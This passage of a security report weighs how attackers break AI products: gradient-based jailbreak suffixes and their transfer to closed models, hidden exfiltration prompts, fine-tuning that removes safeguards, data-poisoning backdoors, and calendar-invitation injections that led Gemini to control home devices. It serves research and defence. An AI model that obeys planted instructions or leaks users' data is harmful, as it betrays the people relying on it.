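Here x is the entire input, including the suffix, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the opening the attacker wants. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.025, which gives a loss of about 3.7. If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.6, so GCG would keep the change.

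Good changes are hard to find. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix, and testing each one requires a run of the model. Gradients make a shortlist possible because they estimate, for each position in the suffix, how much the loss would change with a different token there. The estimate is rough for text, so GCG uses it only to pick the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It then draws 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

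Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. That is fewer than a single step would take without the shortlist. The search takes more computation if the suffix has to work on many requests, because the attacker must test each candidate on all of them. But the attacker can then reuse the suffix on new requests. Zou and colleagues computed one suffix for the open model Vicuna-7B using 25 harmful requests, and it worked on 98% of 100 new ones. A suffix computed the same way for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%.

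### From open models to closed ones

GCG needs the weights, which the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish. Zou and colleagues therefore computed suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and added them to requests sent to closed models. This method is called transfer, and it worked surprisingly well in 2023.

| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | With several suffixes to try |
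|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous, because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any one complied. Still, an attacker without access to GPT-4's weights could more than triple the success rate by pasting in one string.

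Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that too much optimisation can hurt transfer. In one run, success on closed models rose during the first half and then fell, apparently because the suffix became too specific to the open models.

Later results are less impressive. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a single trial that failed to reproduce the figures for GPT-4 and, to some extent, PaLM-2, probably because the vendors had taken countermeasures. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on GCG, computed a suffix on Vicuna that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models.

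In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether injections computed on one model work on others when the target is an agent and the attacker needs a particular action, not just a forbidden answer. They computed the injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and selected task pairs where the attack had worked on that model at least some of the time. Injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded in 47.5% of runs on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

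So the attacks transferred fairly well within one family of models and poorly outside it. This only weakly supports the idea that attackers can use open models to develop attacks on closed ones, at least for text. But Hofer and colleagues used only a very small source model and did not test whether injections computed on several large open models would transfer better, as Zou and colleagues' use of several models might suggest.

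Research on internals could also make transfer more reliable. Ball and Hasrati (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties that predict whether a suffix will transfer. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing. Transfer was more likely if the request activated this direction weakly and the suffix pushed the activations strongly away from it. The size of the suffix's other effects on the activations also mattered, while similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less. Ball and Hasrati used these findings to make attacks more successful, which someone who saw only a model's answers could not have done in the same way.

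Hofer and colleagues also tested a version of GCG that proposed swaps at random instead of using the gradient, but otherwise worked the same way. On two sets of tasks, it succeeded in about 33% of cases, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Both versions still used the loss to choose among the candidates, so a numerical score may be more useful than the gradient for this kind of attack. An attacker can sometimes get a score without the weights.

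### A prompt that hides its purpose

Optimisation can also produce text a person can't understand, an advantage that success rates on refusals and agent tasks don't measure. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a job applicant who finds a prompt online that is supposed to improve a cover letter. The prompt is a jumble of words and symbols from several languages. The applicant pastes it into a chatbot along with the letter and gets a reply that looks empty. But the reply contains an invisible image, and the model has put names and contact details from the conversation in the image's address. Loading the image sends them to the attacker, as in EchoLeak.

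Fu and colleagues computed such prompts on two open models, Mistral Nemo and GLM-4-9B, then tried them on the same developers' products, Le Chat and ChatGLM. They also tested an ordinary English instruction with the same goal. The test used 25 conversations about job, visa and similar applications, with one attempt per conversation.

| Product and prompt | Produced a working image address | Personal details captured when it did |
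|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, optimised prompt | 100% | 41.2% |
| Le Chat, plain English | 44% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, best optimised prompt | 92% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 48.1% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much leaked overall. On Le Chat, the optimised prompt captured about 41% of the personal details and the English one about 21%. On ChatGLM, the figures were about 58% and 19%. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few conversations. Another optimised prompt captured nothing useful on ChatGLM. Fu and colleagues suspect the product was running a model quite different from the open one.

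Access to weights therefore made the theft more reliable and disguised it, though each prompt took many hours of computing to produce. But the theft also worked with the plain English prompt, and both prompts relied on the same gap in the application. Mistral learned of the problem on 9 September 2024 and fixed it four days later by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. ChatGLM's developers had only just begun to fix it when the paper came out in October.

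The attack also relied on an open model close to the one in the product. Fu and colleagues warn that the attack may not transfer where no such model exists.

### A training service that leaked scores

Vendors of closed models have become more careful about revealing token probabilities. Some return none, and others return only those of the most likely tokens. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini revealed similar information.

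Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to suit a particular job. The customer uploads sample inputs with the wanted outputs, and the vendor trains a copy of the model on them. During training, the service reports the training loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the wanted outputs, so that customers can tell whether the training is working. GCG minimises almost exactly the same quantity.

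Labunets and colleagues submitted candidate prompt injections as the inputs and the attacker's desired responses as the outputs. They requested such tiny adjustments that the model effectively stayed the same, so the reported loss described the original Gemini. Google's service shuffled the losses, but in the same way every time for a given number of examples, so the researchers could work out approximately which loss belonged to which candidate.

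The researchers started with 40 injections from a public benchmark and added optimised text before and after each one. To find out how much the leaked losses helped, they also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Target | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with the leaked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

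The leaked loss helped, but nearly half of the improvement came from trying many random additions and keeping the best. When the researchers used the additions computed for Gemini 1.0 Pro on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the leaked loss made little difference. Attacks guided by it succeeded in 86.5% of cases and random ones in 82.5%. With either kind, attempts to send users to a phishing site succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time.

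The attacks cost less than $10 in total because fine-tuning was free at the time. However, a single injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The researchers informed Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google ruled out very small adjustments and required customers to train on at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match a loss to one input. Labunets and colleagues note that such limits also give honest customers less control. They found that the settings of some other vendors' services did not rule out a similar attack, or had not done so in the past.

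Fun-tuning needed no weights or gradients, but it gave an outsider with a developer account the kind of numerical scores that a text-only interface hides. It is evidence that attackers can sometimes do better with more than text-only access, but it does not show that they need to see inside the model.

### Image encoders that resemble one another

Gradient-based attacks transfer much better with images. Before a model can discuss a picture, a component called an image encoder turns it into lists of numbers. Many open models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which anyone can download. Vendors of closed models generally do not reveal their encoders, but attacks developed against open encoders often work on closed models too, which suggests that the encoders have a lot in common.

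*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters a picture of, say, a dog so that a person might still see a dog while the model describes a bus. The attacker uses gradients from several open encoders to make small changes to the dog picture's pixels until the encoders' numbers for it resemble those for a picture of a bus, both for the whole image and for patches within it. The attacker also varies the brightness and colour balance during the calculation to make the result depend less on the quirks of any one encoder.

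Jia and colleagues found that their method consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models beforehand. When they first used the target model's answers to learn which parts of a picture most affected those answers, the best rate was 97%.

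These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3.3% to 12.1% of the time on six closed models under a strict standard that required a similarity score of 0.9. So an attacker can often get a model to describe roughly the wrong thing, but has much less control over the details. Most of these tests also only ask the model to describe the image, and making an agent send an email takes more than changing its description.

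*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) comes closer to a practical attack, using altered images to make shopping agents exceed price limits. Its preliminary figures also show how much a shared encoder matters. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on the version of CLIP used to compute it, but in 39% to 52% on three other encoders. Images computed on just one of two open models worked on GPT-4o in 13% or 16% of cases, while images computed on both worked in 41%.

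For images, gradients from open models do help attackers against recent closed products. A dishonest seller may still have easier options, such as putting misleading text in the product listing, but a human moderator could notice that text, while an altered photograph would look normal.

### Retraining and copying a model

Some attackers want the model itself. Its safety training is stored in its weights, so anyone who has them can change it by training the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning and note that neither MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI nor NIST's taxonomy has an entry for it.

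This attack requires the weights but not much understanding of them. The attacker can use the same software that companies use to adapt open models to their own work, and it computes the gradients. The result also stays useful longer than a jailbreak, because a vendor can block a jailbreak once it becomes known but can't change a copy on someone else's computer. The attacker also runs the application around that copy and can leave out any filters, so repairing the application layer of a commercial product wouldn't help.

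A retrained model is useful for getting harmful information or assistance, but not for stealing data from an AI product, because it doesn't give its owner access to anyone else's mailbox.

Customers can retrain some closed models too, through services like the one Google offered for Gemini. The vendor keeps the weights and can screen the training examples, but Labunets and colleagues caution that encoding the examples can hide their meaning from this screening.

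Copying a model can mean imitating its behaviour or taking its weights. To imitate it, an attacker trains another model on a large number of its answers, which requires only text access. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If Zou and colleagues are right that this training helped their suffixes transfer to the GPT models, attackers can also use imitation to improve other attacks, by computing gradients on their own imitation of a closed model.

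An exact copy requires the weights themselves. A closed model's weights are files on a company's computers, and the obvious way to get them is an ordinary break-in, which requires knowledge of application security rather than of the model's internals. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips that NIST's taxonomy places under model extraction. A thief who obtained the weights would have white-box access to the model and would no longer have to rely on transfer.

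### Backdoors and control of the training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can create one by altering the weights of an open model and publishing the result for others to use. This requires the weights and a victim who installs the altered version. The attacker can also exploit such a victim more conventionally, by putting malicious code in the model file that runs when someone opens it. Kiribuchi and colleagues list this separately, as code injection.

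The attacker can also plant the backdoor before the model exists, by getting documents into its training data. This is called data poisoning. Developers train large models on huge amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean a vast number of documents.

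In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) announced a study that challenges this assumption, which their group at Oxford carried out with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers made each poisoned document from the beginning of a normal text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

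Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With 100 poisoned documents in the training data, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

An attacker could write such documents without access to the model's weights or gradients, neither of which exists in finished form at that point. The attacker does need a way to get text into the training data, which is a different advantage from knowing the model's internals, although both concern the model more than the application around it. According to Anthropic, getting particular documents into the data was already the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number required. Someone who could guarantee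 the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The study's backdoor was also simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models, or for more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code or ignoring safeguards. Earlier research found such behaviour harder to plant. A backdoor would also have to survive the further training developers do before releasing a model.

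An attacker who only wants to influence an assistant's answers over a long period may not need to alter its training. Radware's researchers made an attack persist by storing an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and CodeWall found that an intruder could rewrite the standing instructions of McKinsey's assistant, Lilli.

### Which goals require which access

In the table, an application route is one that exploits the software around the model or the text that software passes to it.

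| Attacker's goal | Access needed | Does a cheaper application route reach the same goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data through someone's assistant | A way to put text in front of the assistant; the weights of a similar open model can raise the success rate | Yes. Plain-language injections and gaps in the display of links or images have been enough |
| Disguise an injection from a person who reads it | The weights of a similar open model, for text like Imprompter's | Often. The attacker can hide the text in an email or invitation, but this does not help if the victim must paste it in |
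| Get a forbidden answer from a closed model | Text access; scores or a similar open model can help | Usually not through a software flaw, but rewording the request needs no internals either |
| Make a model misread a picture that looks normal | Gradients from open image encoders | Not if the picture must look normal; misleading text may achieve the same result |
| Remove a model's safeguards permanently | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts the training examples | No |
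| Plant a hidden trigger in a model | Control of some training data, or the ability to alter the weights and distribute them | Not in the model itself; changing an assistant's memory or standing instructions can have a similar effect |
| Imitate a model's behaviour | A large number of its answers | Text access is already enough |
| Obtain an exact copy of a closed model | The file of weights | Yes, if an ordinary break-in reaches the file |

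## Who attacks AI systems, with what skill and at what cost

Researchers have used open models' weights to make injections more reliable and harder to recognise, but criminals may not do the same. The best-known argument that they don't is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, some of whom worked for security companies and Meta, compared academic attacks on machine learning with what companies see in practice, and concluded that real attackers use simple tactics. They wrote before most companies had built products on language models, so their evidence concerns systems that detect phishing and spam.

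### Where the slogan comes from

The paper grew out of a seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems, and found no incident in which anyone had computed gradients.

They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check. The vast majority simply looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 pages that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo, which phishers have known for decades.

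However, the sample of 9,000 contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently accepted it.

The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector they could not see inside. The team that used the fewest queries won, with 320, while the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Academic papers usually measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, which here would have missed the extra time the winners took. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

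Facebook's spam filter shows another reason gradients may be of little use. It has four layers, and the first ones, which don't all use machine learning, block attacks that depend on sending many queries. Facebook uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, gets no immediate answer, and may not know a model was involved.

In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In their conference poster, they use the legal term *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is almost impossible to provide, and call for forensic methods for recognising an optimised input after an attack. Without such methods, an investigator might mistake a successful gradient-based attack for an ordinary model error.

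Later papers repeat the finding without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that looks for intruders in network traffic, cites Apruzzese for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection.

### What Microsoft's red team adds

By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. They give several reasons for preferring simple attacks. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The model is also only one component of the system, and the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several components. Finally, handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely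 than computed suffixes like those from GCG.

In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. Anyone with basic image-editing software could have done this.

Another operation took more skill. The team first found out which internal functions the application had by prompting it in a language that is rare in training data. It then planted instructions in content that the application would read, which led the model to write a script that called those functions and sent out private user data when it ran. The team wrote all the injections by hand, but had to understand both the model's behaviour and the software around it.

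This is good evidence that attackers can break generative AI products without gradients. It is weaker evidence about how often gradients would have helped, because the report does not give the number of operations in which the team tried them. A growing share of the operations also tested whether products would generate harmful content, rather than whether someone could break into them. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on Apruzzese and colleagues' study of older systems for what criminals do. Neither team measured criminal attacks on products built around language models.

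### Instructions planted on web pages

Outsiders can look for such attacks on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found about 3,300 more through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

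Most of the people who wrote the injections were not trying to steal from anyone. In the web archive, site operators had added about 81% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away from their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. About 1,500 of all the injections were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Only 220 in the archive were in comments and other user contributions, the route Zenity's researchers used to attack Atlas.

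The injections were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues tested how 13 models responded to such pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models also received the page's structure.

Google scanned the same public archive and published its results in April 2026. It too found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to turn AI systems away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of advanced methods, including the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The security company Forcepoint also reported live injections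 the same week Google published its results, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Some attackers are clearly criminals. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 injection attempts in its code. These were meant to make any AI system reviewing the advertisement approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal or buy a pair of running shoes.

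The fraudsters, too, seem to have relied more on persuasive language than on mathematics. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the techniques for bypassing models' safeguards as social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as a test. It knows of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one in the advertisement fooled a working review system. It also rates severity by the attacker's intent rather than the chance of success, so an instruction to an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no system would carry it out.

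### Injection tools for sale

In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that it had found sellers on criminal forums advertising tools that put hidden instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. One tool writes the instructions in white text on a white background, and another presents them as a meeting agenda.

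The products look unfinished. One generator puts a command to send out spreadsheets in a PDF's underlying code, and Proofpoint doubts that an AI agent would process it there as intended. Proofpoint has not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale, and it calls the methods experimental. It says criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the research in August, but its title suggests a larger shift than Proofpoint observed.

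Criminals already attack the ordinary software in AI products. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, lists confirmed exploitation of AI gateways, agents, workflow tools and software for building models.

| Activity | Who has done it | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chains like EchoLeak and SearchLeak | Security researchers | They worked on real products, but there is no public evidence of criminal use |
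| Instructions to AI systems on web pages | Mostly the sites' own operators | At most 8% compliance in tests |
| Injections aimed at AI reviewers of advertisements | Fraudsters | No confirmed case |
| Paid generators of malicious emails, files and invitations | Sellers on criminal forums | Advertised, but no regular or large-scale use observed |
| Exploiting software flaws in AI gateways, agents and workflow tools | Attackers whom the count does not identify | Confirmed exploitation |

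### What the records miss

Researchers and criminals leave very different evidence. Researchers publish attacks that worked, usually on famous products, and seldom mention the months they spent finding nothing. Vendors ask them to delay publication until the flaw is fixed, so the original attack often no longer works by the time the public learns of it. The published cases therefore show what was possible, but not how easily a typical attacker could have done it or how often anyone did.

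The web scans, by contrast, were likely to miss more carefully written attacks, such as the EchoLeak email, because both scans began by searching for known phrases like those telling a model to ignore earlier instructions. That email would also have been in a private mailbox, which a public scan can't reach. Google's scan also left out most social media.

A careful thief may also leave little evidence for outsiders to find, as EchoLeak showed. VulnCheck's count may miss successful injections because it covers only flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and an injection may not exploit a listed flaw.

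Commercial interests can bias reporting in the other direction. Unit 42, Proofpoint and VulnCheck all belong to companies that sell security products or data, and have reason to publicise new threats. Their reports of limited activity are therefore more persuasive. Unit 42 writes that attackers are already using injection as a weapon, but admits that it has no confirmed case of an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker.

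The records provide fairly good evidence that crude injections are common and mostly ineffective, but much less evidence about skilled, targeted attacks, whether or not those attacks use gradients.

### What an attack costs and what it earns

There is an economic reason to expect simple attacks even where records are poor. An attacker weighs the likely gain against the cost and prefers the cheapest way to reach a goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the defender's task as raising the cost of an attack above what the attacker could gain. They say expensive attacks are scarce because most models are cheap to jailbreak.

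For an attack on *n* targets, the expected profit is

profit = n × p × V − F − n × c

Here *p* is the chance of success against each target, *V* is the value of one success, *F* is the cost of developing the attack, and *c* is the cost of each attempt. Suppose a stolen mailbox is worth $1,000 to a criminal and sending an email costs almost nothing. The criminal can write an injection in plain English for $10 or compute a better one for $500.

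| Injection | Cost to develop | Chance of success | Profit from 1 target | Profit from 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | $10 | 5% | $40 | $4,990 |
| Optimised | $500 | 10% | −$400 | $9,500 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the cheapest attack is not always the most profitable. An attacker with only one target loses money on the optimised injection. With ten or more targets, the attacker earns more from it than from the plain one, because they pay to develop it only once. Whether the slogan about gradients holds therefore depends partly on how many victims an attacker can reach with the same text.

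Optimised attacks are less attractive in practice because text that attackers compute on one model often fails on others, so it may not work on the product's model. The vendor can also fix a cloud service for every customer at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, ending the attacker's income before it covers the development cost. An old flaw in software that customers install themselves can stay profitable for longer because some customers never update.

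Computing time may not be the main expense. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that optimising a malicious input is not the expensive part of cybercrime, and who considers it harder to build a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature. A vendor could easily block a single gibberish suffix after seeing it, so a criminal who wanted to reuse the method would also need such a tool.

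Criminals may find it cheaper to trick people than to attack AI systems. If a phishing email can get an employee's password, a criminal doesn't need to learn how the employee's AI assistant responds to instructions. Proofpoint expects more criminals to attack AI applications as the number of worthwhile targets grows. Google expects the same and says AI agents are lowering attackers' costs.

Whether an attack is worth its cost also depends on the attacker's goal. An intelligence service might value one particular mailbox at far more than $1,000, and could then justify months of work for a small chance of success. Someone who wants to remove an open model's safeguards already has the weights, so using gradients may be the cheapest option. If defenders block nearly all plain-language injections, attackers will have more reason to try expensive methods, but they could pay for more attempts at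 finding wording that works instead of using gradients.

### Attacks with a calendar invitation

Security experts carried out most of the published attacks, so it is unclear how much of their expertise an attacker needs. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, set out to disprove the belief that attacks on AI products require access to the model's internals, expensive graphics processors or expertise in attacking machine learning. They used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 kinds of attack on assistants that run on Google's Gemini.

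In one attack, researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the title along with the rest of the calendar. After the user thanked it, Gemini opened the windows in the user's home. Other invitations deleted an event, turned on a boiler, or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation.

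Nassi and colleagues rated each attack's practicality on six factors, giving up to three points per factor. They gave nearly all the attacks the same ratings.

| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 |
| Expertise | Computing skills at the level of a bachelor's degree | 2 |
| Opportunity | At any time | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | An email address | 2 |
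| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| Action by the victim | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for the top category, "very likely". If the attacks required someone with a doctorate in AI, expertise would score one point and the average would drop to 2.33, which counts as "likely".

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not test how many graduates could complete the task. Some of the attacks also depended on insight into Gemini's design. Google had prevented the part of Gemini that reads calendars from directly starting the part that controls home appliances. The researchers got round this by delaying the instructions until the user's next message. A graduate could send a finished invitation in less than a day, but might take much longer to think of the delay.

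Possible attackers include people who would never buy a hacking tool. Nassi and colleagues mention a jealous spouse, a boss who wants to know where an employee is, and a burglar. Someone the victim knows may have an advantage, because some calendars automatically add invitations only from known senders.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google says it responded before the research became public by adding more requests for confirmation, handling web addresses more strictly and improving its detection of injections.

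### Building a chain and copying one

The Gemini attacks were simpler than EchoLeak because the assistant's own tools could do the damage. EchoLeak, Aim's attack on Copilot, also required flaws in the surrounding software, and Aim's researchers spent about three months studying the product. No one has published a test of whether novices could do the same, but it seems unlikely that many could without help.

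Copying a working chain takes much less skill. Someone who received the finished email would only have to change the address that collected the data, without understanding why the message got past the classifier. The web scans show that people readily copy injections, since a few dozen templates account for nearly all of them.

A copied attack chain works only until the vendor fixes one of its steps. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before Aim described it, so a novice who read the article would have learned the method without gaining a working attack. Varonis later built SearchLeak using another permitted Microsoft service. Recognising that this service would do the same job took skill that someone who only copies attacks lacks.

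The injection generators that Proofpoint found write and hide the instructions, but the advertised examples contain only commands to upload or send files. That might be enough against an assistant with permission to do so, but against one like Copilot in 2025, the buyer would still have to find a way to get the data out.

### AI as a source of web security skill

A novice can now get some of the missing expertise from an AI system. CodeWall's agent started with only a domain name and found the database flaw in McKinsey's Lilli. If an agent can do this reliably, its user needs to know very little about SQL injection.

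AI seems to have made flaws easier to find, judging by the number of recorded vulnerabilities. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* counts 48,196 new CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for 2025. By the middle of 2026, new entries were running more than 46% above the original forecast, a pace that pointed to roughly 66,000 for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The forecasters attributed the rise partly to AI-assisted discovery and partly to changes in how people report flaws, so not all of the increase reflects new skill.

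In the first half of 2026, published vulnerabilities increased by 45% over the previous six months, but known exploited ones increased by only 10%, according to The Next Web. VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities in that half-year. It also reports that attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

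Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that researchers found with AI than other flaws. VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. Many attackers probably already know of more flaws than they can use. The figures are weak evidence about flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret, because those enter the catalogue only if someone else discovers them.

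Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 and attributed part of the increase in exploits to demonstration code written by AI. Much of that code did not work or was fake. A novice who cannot tell working code from convincing fakes still needs some expertise, or an AI system that can test the code as well as write it.

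### AI as a source of skill with models

AI systems can also find wording that makes other models misbehave. Google DeepMind's attacking agents and OpenAI's GPT-Red did this by trial and error, without access to their targets' weights. Microsoft's red team publishes a simpler tool, PyRIT, for free. It rewords prompts, disguises them with encodings, and evaluates the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can automatically jailbreak a target with the help of a model that has no safeguards. They published it to help other organisations test their products, but attackers can download it too.

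One person could use AI to look for a gap in a product's link filter and to write the email that exploits it. The attack still takes skill with models, which in one sense weakens the claim that application-security knowledge is enough. But the distinction between the two skills matters less in practice, because the attacker no longer needs to have either one personally.

Posts on criminal forums suggest that few attackers have got this far. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a knowledge gap on these forums, where members ask one another for help with basic setup and access to AI tools. It also reports an increase in offers to hire AI specialists, including prompt engineers, since January 2026. Rapid7 (2026) finds that most buyers of criminal AI tools use them for everyday fraud, not complex malware.

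### Agents that design gradient-based attacks

AI can supply the mathematical skill that attackers supposedly lack. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published attack methods, most of them related to GCG, and a program that measured how well each method worked with a fixed amount of computation. The agents proposed a new search procedure for computing the malicious text, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

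In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The goal was to make it label harmful questions as safe, including ones about chemical and biological weapons. On 40 questions the agent had not seen while designing its methods, its best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

The second experiment tested whether an agent's attack method would work on models other than those it was developed on. The agent developed the method on three small models, where the task was to make each model produce a random series of tokens. The researchers then used the method against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The method succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. The goal was only to make the model output one particular word,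 which is much easier than stealing a document through an agent.

The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing methods, and rarely devised new ones. They did much worse when the researchers gave them only GCG and an internet connection instead of the full collection of attacks. On the random-token task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the collection and 2.12 without it (lower is better). But attackers don't have to assemble that collection, because the researchers have published the attacks and the code for testing them.

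*Claudini* weakens the argument that criminals avoid gradients because the mathematics is too difficult. However, attackers would still need access to the model's weights. The method developed on small models worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, but it computed each malicious text using that model's own gradients, which were available to an attacker only because Meta had published the weights.

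## What defenders should fix first

Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team argue that developers must assume a model will produce arbitrary output once it reads untrusted text, and that it will reveal any private information in its input. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance above zero of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

That result doesn't show that attackers can find the prompt with reasonable effort, and most injections fail. But web developers treat all browser input as hostile even though most visitors are honest. A developer who likewise assumes that someone can fool the model can work out what would happen if they did.

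### The lethal trifecta

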